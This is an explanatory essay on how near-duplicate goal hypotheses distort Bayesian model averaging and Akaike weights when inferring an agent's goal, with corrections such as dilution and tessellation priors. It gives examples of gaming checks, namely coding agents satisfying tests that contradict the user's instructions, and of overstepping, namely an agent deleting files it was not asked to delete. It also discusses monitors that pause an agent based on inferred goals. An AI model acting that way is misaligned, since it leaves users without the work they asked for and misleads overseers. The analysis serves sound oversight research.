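# Near-duplicate goal hypotheses in model averaging: how they distort the weights and how to correct for them

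## Weighing several explanations of an agent's goal

Model averaging is a statistical method that combines the predictions of several competing models, giving each a weight that depends on how well it fits the data. The same method can be used to predict the behavior of an agent whose goal is uncertain. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a mouse in a maze or a language model that edits code. From a record of the agent's actions, an observer lists the goals it might be pursuing, gives each a weight, and predicts from the whole list. If several goals on the list are nearly the same, their combined weight increases with their number, and they can outweigh a distinct explanation just because it is listed only once.

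People attribute goals because it helps them explain and predict behavior. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have studied the practice for decades, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to artificial agents.

### From a goal to a probability

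A goal hypothesis is a possible description of what an agent is pursuing, precise enough to let us calculate how likely the agent's observed behavior would be if the description were true. "The mouse wants cheese" is not precise enough unless we also specify how much the mouse values the cheese, how much it wants to avoid a detour, and how often it makes mistakes.

The usual formal version of a goal is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every step the agent might take. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a goal this way in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* and illustrate it with a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which usually lies in the top-left corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" are different reward functions, but in most of these mazes the same path is best under both.

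A reward function alone does not give a probability for behavior. For that the observer also needs a model of how the agent chooses, and the standard one is the noisily rational agent, or Boltzmann model, which *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits to Luce and Ziebart. For each available action the observer works out an action value, Q: the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards discounted, if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(β × Q):

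P(action | situation, goal) = exp(β × Q(action)) / [sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions]

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes almost certain to choose the best action. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the probability of a whole record of behavior by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices, assuming the choices are independent once the action values are fixed.

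The formula is more a convenient assumption than a finding about how agents err. It makes worse mistakes rarer and gives equally bad mistakes the same probability, but real agents can favor one mistake over another that is equally bad. Arghal and colleagues had a language-model agent walk through small grid worlds to a goal square, and one version included a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward it. An observer could treat those moves as noise or add a hypothesis in which keys carry their own reward.

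Beliefs complicate this further, because a mouse that heads for an empty corner may want cheese and wrongly believe it is there. With animals, observers can largely take the drives for granted and infer the beliefs. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that with language models both drives and beliefs are uncertain, which leaves the attribution badly underdetermined.

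### Prior, posterior and average

Before looking at the behavior, the observer gives each hypothesis a prior probability. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed behavior. The observer multiplies each prior by the corresponding likelihood, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities.

Suppose the mouse reaches a junction where one branch leads to the corner of the maze and the other to the cheese. Each hypothesis gives an action value of 1 to the branch leading to its goal and 0 to the other, and β is 2. The observer starts out fairly confident that the mouse wants cheese, but the mouse takes the corner branch.

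| | Go to the cheese | Go to the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of the move | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.095 | 0.176 |
| Posterior | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The ratio of the two likelihoods, about 7.4, is the Bayes factor. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives the posterior odds. The corner hypothesis started at odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, so its posterior odds are 0.25 × 7.4, or about 1.85. If the cheese had been in the corner, both hypotheses would have given the move the same probability, so the Bayes factor would have been 1 and the observer would have learned nothing about which goal the mouse has.

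Chipman, George and McCulloch (2001), in *The Practical Implementation of Bayesian Model Selection*, set out the same scheme for any list of models, including models with unknown parameters. The noise level β is usually unknown. The marginal likelihood then replaces the likelihood. It is the probability a model gives to the data, averaged over the unknown parameters according to their prior. Suppose the observer thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The corner hypothesis now gives the move a probability of 0.806 (the average of 0.731 and 0.881) and the cheese hypothesis gives it 0.194. The Bayes factor drops to about 4.2 and the posterior of the corner hypothesis to 0.51, so uncertainty about how often the mouse blunders leaves the two hypotheses almost equally probable.

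Bayesian model averaging means predicting with all the models, each weighted by its posterior probability. With β back at 2, an observer who considers only the corner hypothesis expects the mouse to take the corner branch at the next such junction with probability 0.88. Averaging over both hypotheses gives 0.61. Chipman and colleagues note that, when prediction is the only aim and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happens, the average has the best expected score. That result assumes the priors are correct, which is a strong assumption. If the score also penalizes complicated models, picking a single model can score better.

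### Akaike weights

Many scientists would rather not state priors at all, and the most common alternative starts from the Akaike information criterion, AIC. For a model with K adjustable parameters,

AIC = −2 × log(maximized likelihood) + 2K

A lower AIC is better. The first term rewards fit and the second penalizes each parameter. Akaike derived AIC to estimate how much information a model loses when it approximates reality, relative to the other candidates, so none of the candidates has to be true. To turn AICs into weights, Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, subtract the lowest AIC on the list from each model's AIC, call the difference Δ, and make each weight proportional to exp(−Δ/2). Three models with AICs of 100, 102 and 110 get weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. By their rule of thumb, a model with Δ of 2 or less has substantial support and one with Δ above 10 has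 essentially none.

Goal inference already supplies the main quantity needed to compute AIC. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for instance, fits a Boltzmann model to a language-model agent's moves by minimizing the negative log-likelihood. Twice that minimum is the first term of AIC.

Akaike weights are the non-Bayesian counterpart of posterior probabilities. But Burnham and Anderson show that in large samples these weights equal the posterior probabilities under a particular prior, which depends on the sample size and the number of parameters in each model.

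### Why keep the hypotheses that are losing

In 1890, long before these formulas existed, the geologist Thomas Chamberlin recommended considering several explanations at once, a method he called multiple working hypotheses. As Burnham and Anderson describe it, the investigator entertains several well-supported hypotheses, gathers data, adds new or more elaborate hypotheses and only gradually drops those with little support. Their multimodel inference is a quantitative version of this method, and Burnham, Anderson and Huyvaert (2010), in *AIC model selection and multimodel inference in behavioral ecology*, recommend it to biologists as a replacement for the usual significance tests. Burnham and Anderson want the list of models kept short, and see no justification for analyzing hundreds or thousands unless prediction is the only objective or the work is at its most exploratory.

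Observers have strong reason not to settle early on one explanation of an agent's goal, because behavior so often fits more than one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on video-game levels where a coin always lay at the far right end. When the coin was moved elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. An observer who saw only the training levels could not have known whether the goal was to get the coin or to reach the end, and one who had ruled out the second as far-fetched would have predicted the wrong behavior.

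Coding agents raise the same problem in practice. An agent that wants to do what the user asked and an agent that wants the tests to pass will usually write much the same code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguished the two goals by altering tests to contradict the written instructions, and found that leading models often satisfied the tests anyway. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats this as a continuing problem with current agents.

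Outside the laboratory, no one sets up such a conflict. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a survey of reported incidents, gives the example of a coding agent that deletes files it was not asked to delete. The agent may have an objective at odds with the user's, or it may have misread or forgotten the instructions. The survey's automated classifier is instructed to treat unclear cases as ordinary errors. That rule is reasonable for a conservative count of incidents, but a yes-or-no label discards any probability that remained on the other explanation.

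Discarding a hypothesis is also hard to undo, because Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it, and a weight of zero stays at zero. Suppose the observer of the mouse drops the cheese hypothesis after that first move, when its weight is 0.35, and the mouse then goes for the cheese at the next two junctions. An observer who had kept both hypotheses would now give cheese a weight of 0.97, while the one who dropped it still puts all the weight on the corner. Waiting for more data before choosing does not always settle the matter either. Bajgar and colleagues note that several reward functions can explain the same behavior equally well even with unlimited demonstrations.

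The main argument for keeping fewer hypotheses is that each one needs its own predictions at every step, which can take a lot of computation. *AutoToM* (2025), a system for inferring mental states, therefore removes unlikely hypotheses before it runs the full Bayesian calculation. The system in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) drops the least likely sets of user goals as a conversation goes on, but it also proposes new ones, so a set dropped by mistake can return.

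### Goals proposed by a language model

Until recently a researcher had to write the list of hypotheses by hand. Language models can now write it. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, built a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes hypotheses about what an agent prefers, 20 of them in the main experiments.
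2. Each hypothesis gets a prior, which in the first study was the same for all.
3. At each step the language model estimates how likely each possible action would be if a given hypothesis were true.
4. Once the agent has acted, ordinary code applies Bayes' rule and passes the posterior on as the prior for the next step.

In the first study, an agent walks past a Chinese restaurant toward a Japanese one, finds it closed, turns back and eats Chinese food. The sensible reading is that it likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. The system assigned that hypothesis a posterior of 48.4%, while the same language model assigned it 1.2% when prompted directly for the probabilities. In a second version, the agent turns back even though the Japanese restaurant is open, and the system's posterior for that hypothesis correctly fell to 0.3%.

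Applying Bayes' rule in code instead of in the language model helped the weaker models most. With Gemma 2, the system's posteriors correlated at 0.68 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer when code applied the rule, and at about zero when the model applied it. GPT-4o did well either way. The language model still estimates the likelihoods directly, without a reward function or β, so the posterior can be no better than those estimates.

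Other groups use the same basic design. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build something together. The robot has a language model predict what the person would do under each possible target, compares the predictions with what the person did, and keeps a probability for every target.

All of these weights, Bayesian or not, are shares of a fixed total, so they depend on which hypotheses are on the list. A goal that nobody proposed gets no weight, however well it would have fitted. Burnham and Anderson point out that the ratio of two Akaike weights does not depend on the other models, but the weights themselves do. In the earlier example, removing the model with an AIC of 102 raises the weight of the best model from 0.73 to 0.99 without any new data.

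A language model's list of hypotheses can also contain near-duplicates. In another study by Gelpí and colleagues, the system inferred a coworker's tastes from her lunches. One of its 20 hypotheses was that she loves comfort food, and another was that she prefers simple home-cooked meals and enjoys "comfort food classics". Only one was about Thai food. A uniform prior over that list would give comfort food a probability of 2/20 and Thai food 1/20.

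## What near-duplicates do to the weights

Giving comfort food two entries and Thai food one is a mild imbalance, but more near-duplicates can reverse the observer's conclusion. For example, an observer might be trying to infer whether a coding agent wants the tests to pass or wants to do what the user asked.

Suppose an observer has watched a coding agent fix bugs and has a list of ten hypotheses about its goal. Nine are versions of "make the visible tests pass", meaning the tests the agent can read and run. For example, the agent might want every test in the project's test folder to pass, the test command to finish without an error, or the share of passing tests to be as high as possible. The tenth is "do what the user asked".

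The nine are variants, meaning goal hypotheses that differ only slightly in wording, parameters or predictions. The observer treats them as one explanation, called a family, and the family weight is the sum of their weights. The tenth hypothesis is their rival because it predicts different behavior in at least some situations.

### Nine variants against one rival

Suppose the agent's record is three times as likely under the rival as under each of the nine variants. If the observer gives all ten hypotheses a prior of 0.10, the rival's prior times its likelihood is 0.30 on a scale where each variant gets 0.10, and the variants total 0.90. Dividing by the overall total of 1.20 gives the rival a posterior of 0.25 and the family 0.75. The observer concludes that the agent is probably trying to pass tests, even though the rival fits the record better than any of the variants.

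An observer who gives half the prior to the rival and splits the other half among the variants gets the opposite answer from the same record, with 0.75 for the rival and 0.25 for the family.

Dividing the prior this way creates a different problem when the evidence favors the variants, because the rival can still end up with the largest single weight. Suppose the family and the rival each keep a prior of 0.5, and each variant fits the evidence three times as well as the rival. The family then correctly gets a total weight of 0.75, but each variant gets only 0.083, while the rival gets 0.25.

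| | Equal priors, rival fits 3 times better | Half-and-half prior, rival fits 3 times better | Half-and-half prior, variants fit 3 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of the rival | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prior of each variant | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Posterior of the rival | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Posterior of the family | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Posterior of each variant | 0.083 | 0.028 | 0.083 |

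The posteriors in the left and right columns are identical, although the record favored the rival in one case and the family in the other. Someone who sees only the ten final weights cannot tell which of the two the record favored, so an observer who reports weights should also report the priors.

### The general formulas

Call the number of variants m, and let B be the Bayes factor in favor of the rival against any one variant. With equal priors,

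rival's weight = B / (B + m)

family weight = m / (B + m)

each variant's weight = 1 / (B + m)

With B at 3, the rival's weight is 0.75 against one variant, 0.50 against three, 0.25 against nine and 0.09 against thirty, although the agent has done nothing new. Duplicate inflation is this shift of weight to a family from its rivals, caused only by listing more of the family's variants.

Now suppose the variants share a fixed total prior s, however many there are, and the rival has 1 − s. Then

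family weight = s / [s + (1 − s) × B]

each variant's weight = family weight / m

The family weight no longer depends on the number of variants, m. Dilution priors, which fix the total weight of a neighborhood of similar models and spread it over the members, rely on this. But each variant's weight is now divided by m, an effect known as weight splitting. When s is one half, the rival ranks first until the variants fit more than m times better than it does, or more than nine times better in the example.

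Variants rarely fit equally well, and the prior also determines how their likelihoods combine. Under equal priors, the odds of the family against the rival are the sum of the variants' likelihoods divided by the rival's likelihood. Under the half-and-half prior, the average replaces the sum. Adding a badly fitting variant therefore lowers the family's odds under the half-and-half prior, but never under equal priors.

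### What the extra entries cost the rival

Duplicate inflation is easy to miss because, with equal priors, adding variants doesn't change the odds between any two entries. The rival's weight is B times each variant's weight whether the list holds one variant or a hundred, so comparing entries two at a time won't reveal the inflation.

In choice theory, the same property follows from Luce's choice axiom, as Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) explain in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* The standard objection to the axiom is an example in which a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1, so the car and the two buses each get a probability of one third. The probability of driving therefore falls from a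 half to a third, even though the only new option is a bus of a different color.

Preserving the odds would be harmless if the entries were mutually exclusive and the priors matched the observer's beliefs. Bayes' rule over a list assumes that exactly one entry is true. Two wordings of the same goal are either both true or both false, so an observer who rescales the weights to sum to 1 counts that goal twice.

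Logarithms give the size of the handicap. With equal priors, the log-odds of the rival against the family are

ln B − ln m

so m variants cost the rival ln m nats, a nat being the unit of evidence when the logarithm is natural. For nine variants the cost is 2.2 nats. Suppose the rival is the true explanation and an episode, meaning one completed coding task, yields 0.1 nats in its favor on average. That is a weak signal, since it makes the agent's behavior only about 10% more probable under the rival than under a variant. The observer then needs 22 episodes just to cancel the effect of the list.

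The evidence needed to offset the variants grows slowly with their number. Ninety variants require 4.5 nats, or 45 such episodes, only about twice as much as nine. Episodes also differ greatly in how much evidence they provide. If the tests contradict the user's instructions, and the agent does something that has a probability of 0.9 under the rival and 0.1 under each variant, that one episode has a Bayes factor of 9, which is enough to offset nine variants.

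### Exact duplicates and variants that data can tell apart

More data does not remove the effect of exact duplicates. Each new episode multiplies every copy's weight by the same likelihood, so the factor of m in the family's odds remains. If the evidence keeps favoring the rival, its weight will still overtake the family's, but its odds will be nine times lower than they would be without the duplicates. If the tests and the user's wishes never conflict in any task, the odds stay at the value set by the initial list of hypotheses.

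Variants that predict slightly different behavior are another matter. Suppose one variant fits best and each of the other eight loses 0.05 nats to it per episode. Under equal priors, the sum of the nine likelihoods after n episodes is then

1 + 8 × exp(−0.05 × n)

times the likelihood of the best variant. This multiplier works as an effective number of variants. It starts at 9, falls to 3.9 after 20 episodes and to 1.7 after 50, and by 100 episodes it is 1.05. The rival's handicap shrinks from 2.2 nats to almost nothing, and the comparison becomes one between the rival and the best variant.

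How fast this happens depends on how far apart the variants are and on the tasks. If the eight lose only 0.001 nats per episode, the effective number after 100 episodes is still 8.2. "Every test in the folder passes" and "the test command finishes without an error" predict different behavior when the agent can make the command finish without an error by skipping tests. Until a task offers that opportunity, the two hypotheses are effectively duplicates.

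### Which decisions go wrong

An averaged prediction depends only on the family weight, so duplicate inflation distorts it but weight splitting doesn't. Suppose the next task has tests that contradict the instructions, and the probability that the agent satisfies the tests is 0.9 under each variant and 0.1 under the rival. When the record favors the rival, the observer with equal priors predicts 0.70 and the observer with the half-and-half prior predicts 0.30. A supervisor deciding whether to let the agent work unattended would act differently on those two predictions.

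Picking the single most probable entry works under equal priors but can fail under the half-and-half prior, the reverse of averaging. Under equal priors, the top entry is the hypothesis that fits best, however many variants the list contains. In the first case, the observer picks "do what the user asked", which the evidence supports, while the average over the same ten weights leans the other way. Under the half-and-half prior, the average is right, but the observer picks the rival even when every variant fits three times better. The observer can avoid this by adding up the weights within each family before picking.

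Weight splitting also causes problems for thresholds. A monitor might pause the agent when any hypothesis other than "do what the user asked" passes 0.5. In the right-hand column of the table, no variant comes near 0.5, so the monitor doesn't pause the agent, even though the family's total weight is 0.75. A rule that drops every hypothesis below 0.1 is worse, because it deletes all nine variants and leaves the rival with a weight of 1. Systems that discard unlikely hypotheses, such as AutoToM, run this risk whenever the list contains a large family and the cutoff applies to individual weights.

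Choosing the next test is where near-duplicates can waste the most effort. A common way to choose is to calculate how much each possible test would reduce the observer's uncertainty on average, and run the one with the largest reduction. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With weights of 0.25 for the rival and 0.083 for each variant, the entropy is 3.19 bits. It splits into two parts:

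- 0.81 bits concern whether the family or the rival holds.
- 2.38 bits concern which variant holds, if the family does. This is the family weight, 0.75, times log₂ 9.

Three quarters of the uncertainty is over which variant in the family is right, a distinction that hardly matters. Suppose the observer can choose between two experiments. The first sets the visible tests against the user's instructions and always reveals whether the agent belongs with the family or the rival. Its expected information is 0.81 bits. The second gives the agent three failing tests and records which one it fixes first. Three variants predict the fastest test, three predict the first in the file, and three predict the one with the most failures. Under the rival hypothesis, that the agent is doing what the user asked, it is equally likely to start with any of them. The second experiment's expected information is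 1.19 bits, so the observer runs it, even though the rival's weight will stay at exactly 0.25 whichever test the agent fixes first.

Giving the family a fixed share of the prior only sometimes helps here. When the record favors the rival, the half-and-half prior reduces the value of the second test to 0.40 bits, and the observer chooses the first test, which is the useful one. When the record favors the variants, the ten weights are the same as under equal priors, so the observer still chooses the second test. Scoring each test by what it reveals about the family as a whole does work. The first test then scores 0.81 bits and the second scores zero.

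### Redundant models and Akaike weights

Statisticians ran into the same problem with lists of models written by hand. Burnham and Anderson (2002), in *Model Selection and Multimodel Inference*, call it model redundancy. In their first example, an analyst means to compare two models whose AICs differ by 4, which would give Akaike weights of 0.881 and 0.119, but accidentally enters the weaker model twice. The weights become 0.787, 0.106 and 0.106. The better model is still 7.4 times as well supported as either copy, but any average that uses the weights is now distorted.

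The proposed correction is to multiply each model's exp(−Δ/2) by a prior weight before rescaling. The better model gets a prior weight of 1/2, and the two copies get 1/4 each. This returns the better model's weight to 0.881 and gives each copy 0.0596, for the correct total of 0.119.

An analyst can easily enter the same model twice by accident. Burnham and Anderson mention a program for estimating animal numbers that can build two series of models from the same starting model, so that the starting model appears in both. They also write one logistic regression with two different sets of parameters, which gives two formulas that look different but describe the same curve.

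Their most instructive example uses models that are similar but not identical. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping animals, marking them and trapping again. In one model, the behavioral model, an animal's chance of capture changes after its first capture. Four other models let the chance vary from one trapping occasion to the next and differ only in which occasions share a value. Suppose the behavioral model has the lowest AIC and each of the other four is 2 higher. With equal priors, the four "gang up" on the behavioral model, as they put it, and it gets a weight of 0.40. With a prior of 1/2 on the behavioral model and 1/8 on each of the others, it gets 0.73.

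The half-and-half prior needs a justification, and Burnham and Anderson base theirs on knowledge from outside the data. Researchers already knew that restricted versions of the time-varying model had no practical advantage for estimating population size, so the list should have included only two models. An observer of a coding agent seldom has comparable knowledge about which hypotheses are superfluous.

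They also point out that redundancy can be ignored when the behavioral model's AIC is lower than the others' by 10 or more, because it then gets a weight of 0.992 even with equal priors. Since differences in AIC do not depend on what else is on the list, they suggest that a cutoff on those differences may be the safest way to decide which models to keep. Such a cutoff would also keep the nine variants, which the 0.1 threshold excludes. In the first case, each variant has a third of the rival's likelihood, far above the book's example cutoff of about one twentieth.

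Buckland, who brought the issue to Burnham and Anderson's attention, proposed resampling the data many times and counting how often each model comes out best. Two exact copies would then share the wins of one model. Burnham and Anderson thought this reasonable but preferred unequal priors and, above all, a list without redundancy. They doubted that a carefully constructed list would have the problem at all. Their confidence made sense for a biologist with five models, but it is hard to extend to a language model that produces twenty hypotheses in a few seconds.

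Akaike weights were never neutral, so abandoning equal priors does not give up neutrality. Link and Barker (2006), in *Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference*, show that the priors implicit in AIC strongly favor complex models, in some cases so strongly that simpler ones get almost no weight before the data are considered. They recommend choosing the prior weights explicitly, and that choice can include a correction for duplicates.

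### People also follow the list

So far the observer has assigned equal priors by rule. People who estimate probabilities by judgment also tend to spread probability equally over the cases they consider, and the wording of a question affects which cases those are. When asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of next week, they tend to consider two cases, Sunday or some other day, which moves their estimate toward 1/2. When asked which day will be hottest, they tend to consider seven, which moves their estimate for Sunday toward 1/7.

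Psychologists call the resulting bias partition dependence. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports five studies in which people's probabilities leaned toward a uniform distribution over the events the question listed. It proposes that people start by giving every listed event the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

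The effect seems real but smaller than psychologists first thought. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes Ding and Feldman's replication, with 603 American participants, of experiments from 2003. Most scenarios again showed partition dependence. Of the eleven effects they estimated, seven went in the original direction but were smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero.

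According to Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Unpacking a hypothesis into its specific possibilities raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative lowers that probability.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Each read about a young woman with abdominal pain and gave probabilities for a list of diagnoses, which had to add up to 100%. Half had a short list: gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses. Physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while those with the longer list gave the three added diagnoses and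 "none of the above" a total of 69%, though these cover the same possibilities. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the longer one.

The shift also appeared in decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students and said that many diagnoses were possible. A head scan was recommended by 20% of the students when the description mentioned only sinusitis, and by 32% when it mentioned sinusitis and four more serious conditions.

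These physicians were comparing different diseases, such as appendicitis and gastroenteritis, not duplicates. The longer list may have reminded some of them of a disease they had overlooked, in which case the higher figure was an improvement. Redelmeier and colleagues advise clinicians to unpack broad categories and to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. That advice suits the coding agent case too, where the observer has described one side in nine ways and the other in a single phrase. "Do what the user asked" could also have variants, such as following the letter of the request or its evident purpose.

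Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski varied how typical the unpacked example was of its category, and their results went against support theory's prediction about unpacking. They were testing the idea that people interpret a category narrowly, in terms of its typical members. If so, the effect of a longer list on people's estimates depends on which items it adds as well as how many.

### Language models that weigh a list

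A language model that supplies the weights could in principle recognize near-duplicates and adjust for them. Rajput and colleagues tested this with Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each. In the main task, classifying customer requests, they added a paraphrase of the leading wrong answer to a list of two options. On 547 requests where both original answers had real support, the right answer's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640. It would have fallen to about 0.49 if Jev had counted the paraphrase as a full extra entry.

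A smaller model, Kev-4B, scores each option separately and then rescales the scores to add up to 1. With Kev-4B, the paraphrase lowered the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong answer and its copy combined by 0.56 nats, which is most of the ln 2 (0.69 nats) drop that an exact duplicate causes. The goal-inference system of Gelpí and colleagues works more like Kev-4B than like Jev, since its language model scores the hypotheses one at a time and ordinary code then rescales the scores without checking for duplicates.

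The drawback of Jev's tolerance of paraphrases is that its probabilities depend on which other options are listed. Adding any option shifted the odds between the other two, even when the added option was irrelevant and got almost no probability. With 255 options, the typical shift was about 1 nat. Rajput and colleagues conclude that the probabilities are meaningful only relative to the list that produced them. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed this dependence, but the model then chose the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

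An observer who joins near-duplicates with "or" and asks the model to weigh them as one option may still get distorted weights. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) found that models handle such options badly. The study asked models that answer questions about images to choose from a list, then merged some of the options. In one case, a model gave "upper left" a probability of 0.98 but gave the merged option containing "upper left" and "bottom right" only 0.31. The smallest model gave 31% of merged options a probability at least 5 percentage points lower than it had given their most likely member alone. In any consistent set of probabilities, a merged option is at least as likely as each of its members, whether they are rivals or restatements of each other. The problem was milder in the largest model tested, which has 26 billion parameters and is still small by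 current standards.

Language models reproduce the human pattern only partly. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked two models separately about each of three labels, exactly one of which could apply. Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, an excess that support theory predicts in people. Qwen3.8-27B's added up to 0.71 when read from the model's first word. Neither model showed the unpacking effect. Both gave "either X or Y" slightly less probability than "not Z", although the two phrases describe the same event.

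The strongest models are much more consistent, at least on a related task. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event directly, and also for the quantities needed to calculate it by averaging over possible explanations. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Three of the other models stayed inconsistent when Potash reworded the questions. This kind of consistency does not prevent duplicate inflation, because an observer who starts with equal priors on ten entries and makes no mistakes afterwards still gives the rival 0.25.

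Duplicates can occur in the evidence as well as in the list of hypotheses. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, kept the evidence's content fixed and changed only how many separate records it counted as. Splitting one record into several added 10 to 33 percentage points to its influence on the models' decisions, and wrongly merging separate records removed 9 to 32.

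## Dilution priors in Bayesian variable selection

In the coding-agent example, nine variants cost the rival a factor of nine. Near-duplicates can do much more damage in regression, because each one doubles the number of models on the list, and statisticians have designed priors specifically to counter this.­

A regression predicts a response, such as a country's economic growth, from predictors such as schooling, investment and trade. Analysts often have dozens of candidate predictors and no theory that settles which ones matter. Choosing among them is called variable selection. Each subset of the candidates counts as a separate model, including the null model, which has no predictors, so p candidates produce 2^p models and ten candidates produce 1,024. After averaging over the models, analysts usually summarize the result by each predictor's inclusion probability, the total weight of the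 models that contain it.

The simplest prior gives every model the same weight, which is equivalent to including each predictor independently with probability 1/2.

### One distinct predictor and nine near-copies

George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, uses an extreme case to show what is wrong with the equal prior. The first predictor, X1, is uncorrelated with the rest. The others, X2 to Xp, correlate so strongly with each other that any one of them can stand in for any other. X1 might be a country's distance from the sea, and the others might be slightly different measures of schooling. Putting all of them on the list is like adding one new predictor, so the 2^p models come down to four distinct possibilities:

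- the null model
- X1 alone
- at least one of the near-copies, without X1
- X1 together with at least one of the near-copies

An analyst with no other information might reasonably give X1 an even chance of belonging in the model, and the near-copies as a group the same chance. Each of the four possibilities then has a prior of 1/4, however many near-copies there are. The many models within the third possibility share its 1/4, as do those within the fourth, which is why George calls this a dilution prior. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, instead uses "dilution" for the problem, the spreading of posterior probability over many similar models.

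With ten predictors, the equal prior gives the X1-only model and the null model 1/1024 each. The two possibilities that involve near-copies get 511/1024 each. If the response depends on X1 alone, the correct model has a prior probability of about 0.001 instead of 0.25, and each further near-copy halves it. Odds of 511 to 1 are 6.2 nats, compared with the 2.2-nat disadvantage that nine variants gave the rival in the coding-agent example.

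George points out that if each predictor enters independently with some fixed probability, even one other than 1/2, the X1-only model loses weight whenever another near-copy is added to the candidate predictors. The data can't correct this, because a model's marginal likelihood doesn't depend on which other models are considered, so any correction has to come from the prior.

### The tessellation prior and the spinner

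The near-copies among the predictors in George's example are obvious. In real data, correlations between predictors range from weak to strong, so George outlines several ways to build a dilution prior without first sorting the predictors into groups.

The tessellation prior uses geometry. With n observations, a response is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. A model with one predictor can reproduce exactly only the points on a line, and a model with two can reproduce the points on a plane. If the lines or planes of two models lie close together, the models make nearly the same predictions. The tessellation prior compares models with the same number of predictors, and gives each one a weight proportional to the share of all directions that lie closer to it than to any other. Models that crowd together have to divide up the directions around them, while an isolated model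 has a large region to itself. (A tessellation is a division of a surface into cells, in this case the surface of a sphere.)

Calculating the sizes of these regions directly is difficult, but a simulation that George calls the spinner process can estimate them:

1. Draw the number of predictors, q, from a prior over model sizes.
2. Make up a response by drawing n random numbers from a standard normal distribution. This is pure noise, and it points in a random direction, like the spinner in a board game.
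3. Fit every model that has q predictors to the noise, and record which one fits best, meaning the one with the highest R², the share of the variation that it accounts for.

A model's prior is the fraction of rounds it wins. When q is 1, X1 wins half the rounds and the nine near-copies share the other half, or about 1/18 each. An equal prior would give each of the ten one-predictor models 1/10. Buckland's proposal to resample the data and count wins is similar, but the spinner replaces the real response with noise, so the result is a genuine prior.

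If the copies are exact, the spinner can reproduce George's four quarters, but only if the prior over sizes is 1/4 for no predictors, 1/2 for one and 1/4 for two. Two exact copies fit no better than one, so when q is 2 the winner always consists of X1 and a copy.

The method has a weakness with near-copies. A regression that contains two near-copies can use the small difference between them as an extra predictor, because its coefficients can be as large as needed. Nine near-copies form 36 pairs, each with its own difference. If the near-copies deviate from each other in unrelated ways, at least one of those differences will usually fit the noise better than X1 does. When q is 2, the spinner therefore favors pairs of near-copies over pairs that include X1, although George treats a pair of near-copies as no different from a single one.

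The tessellation prior also takes a lot of computation, because finding the winner means comparing every model of a given size. George suggests a local version for use inside a search, which compares only the models that differ from the current one by adding or deleting one predictor. This takes much less computation but dilutes only within those small neighborhoods. Another version skips the first step and picks the model with the highest adjusted R², which includes a penalty for extra predictors.

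### The collinearity prior

George's second proposal is much easier to compute. It starts from the coin-tossing prior and multiplies each model's weight by a function of |R|, the determinant of the correlation matrix of the model's predictors. The determinant is 1 when the predictors are uncorrelated and falls toward 0 as they become redundant. For two predictors with correlation r, it equals 1 − r². George suggests multiplying by the determinant or its square root. A model with two predictors correlated at 0.99 would keep 2% of its weight, or 14% with the square root.

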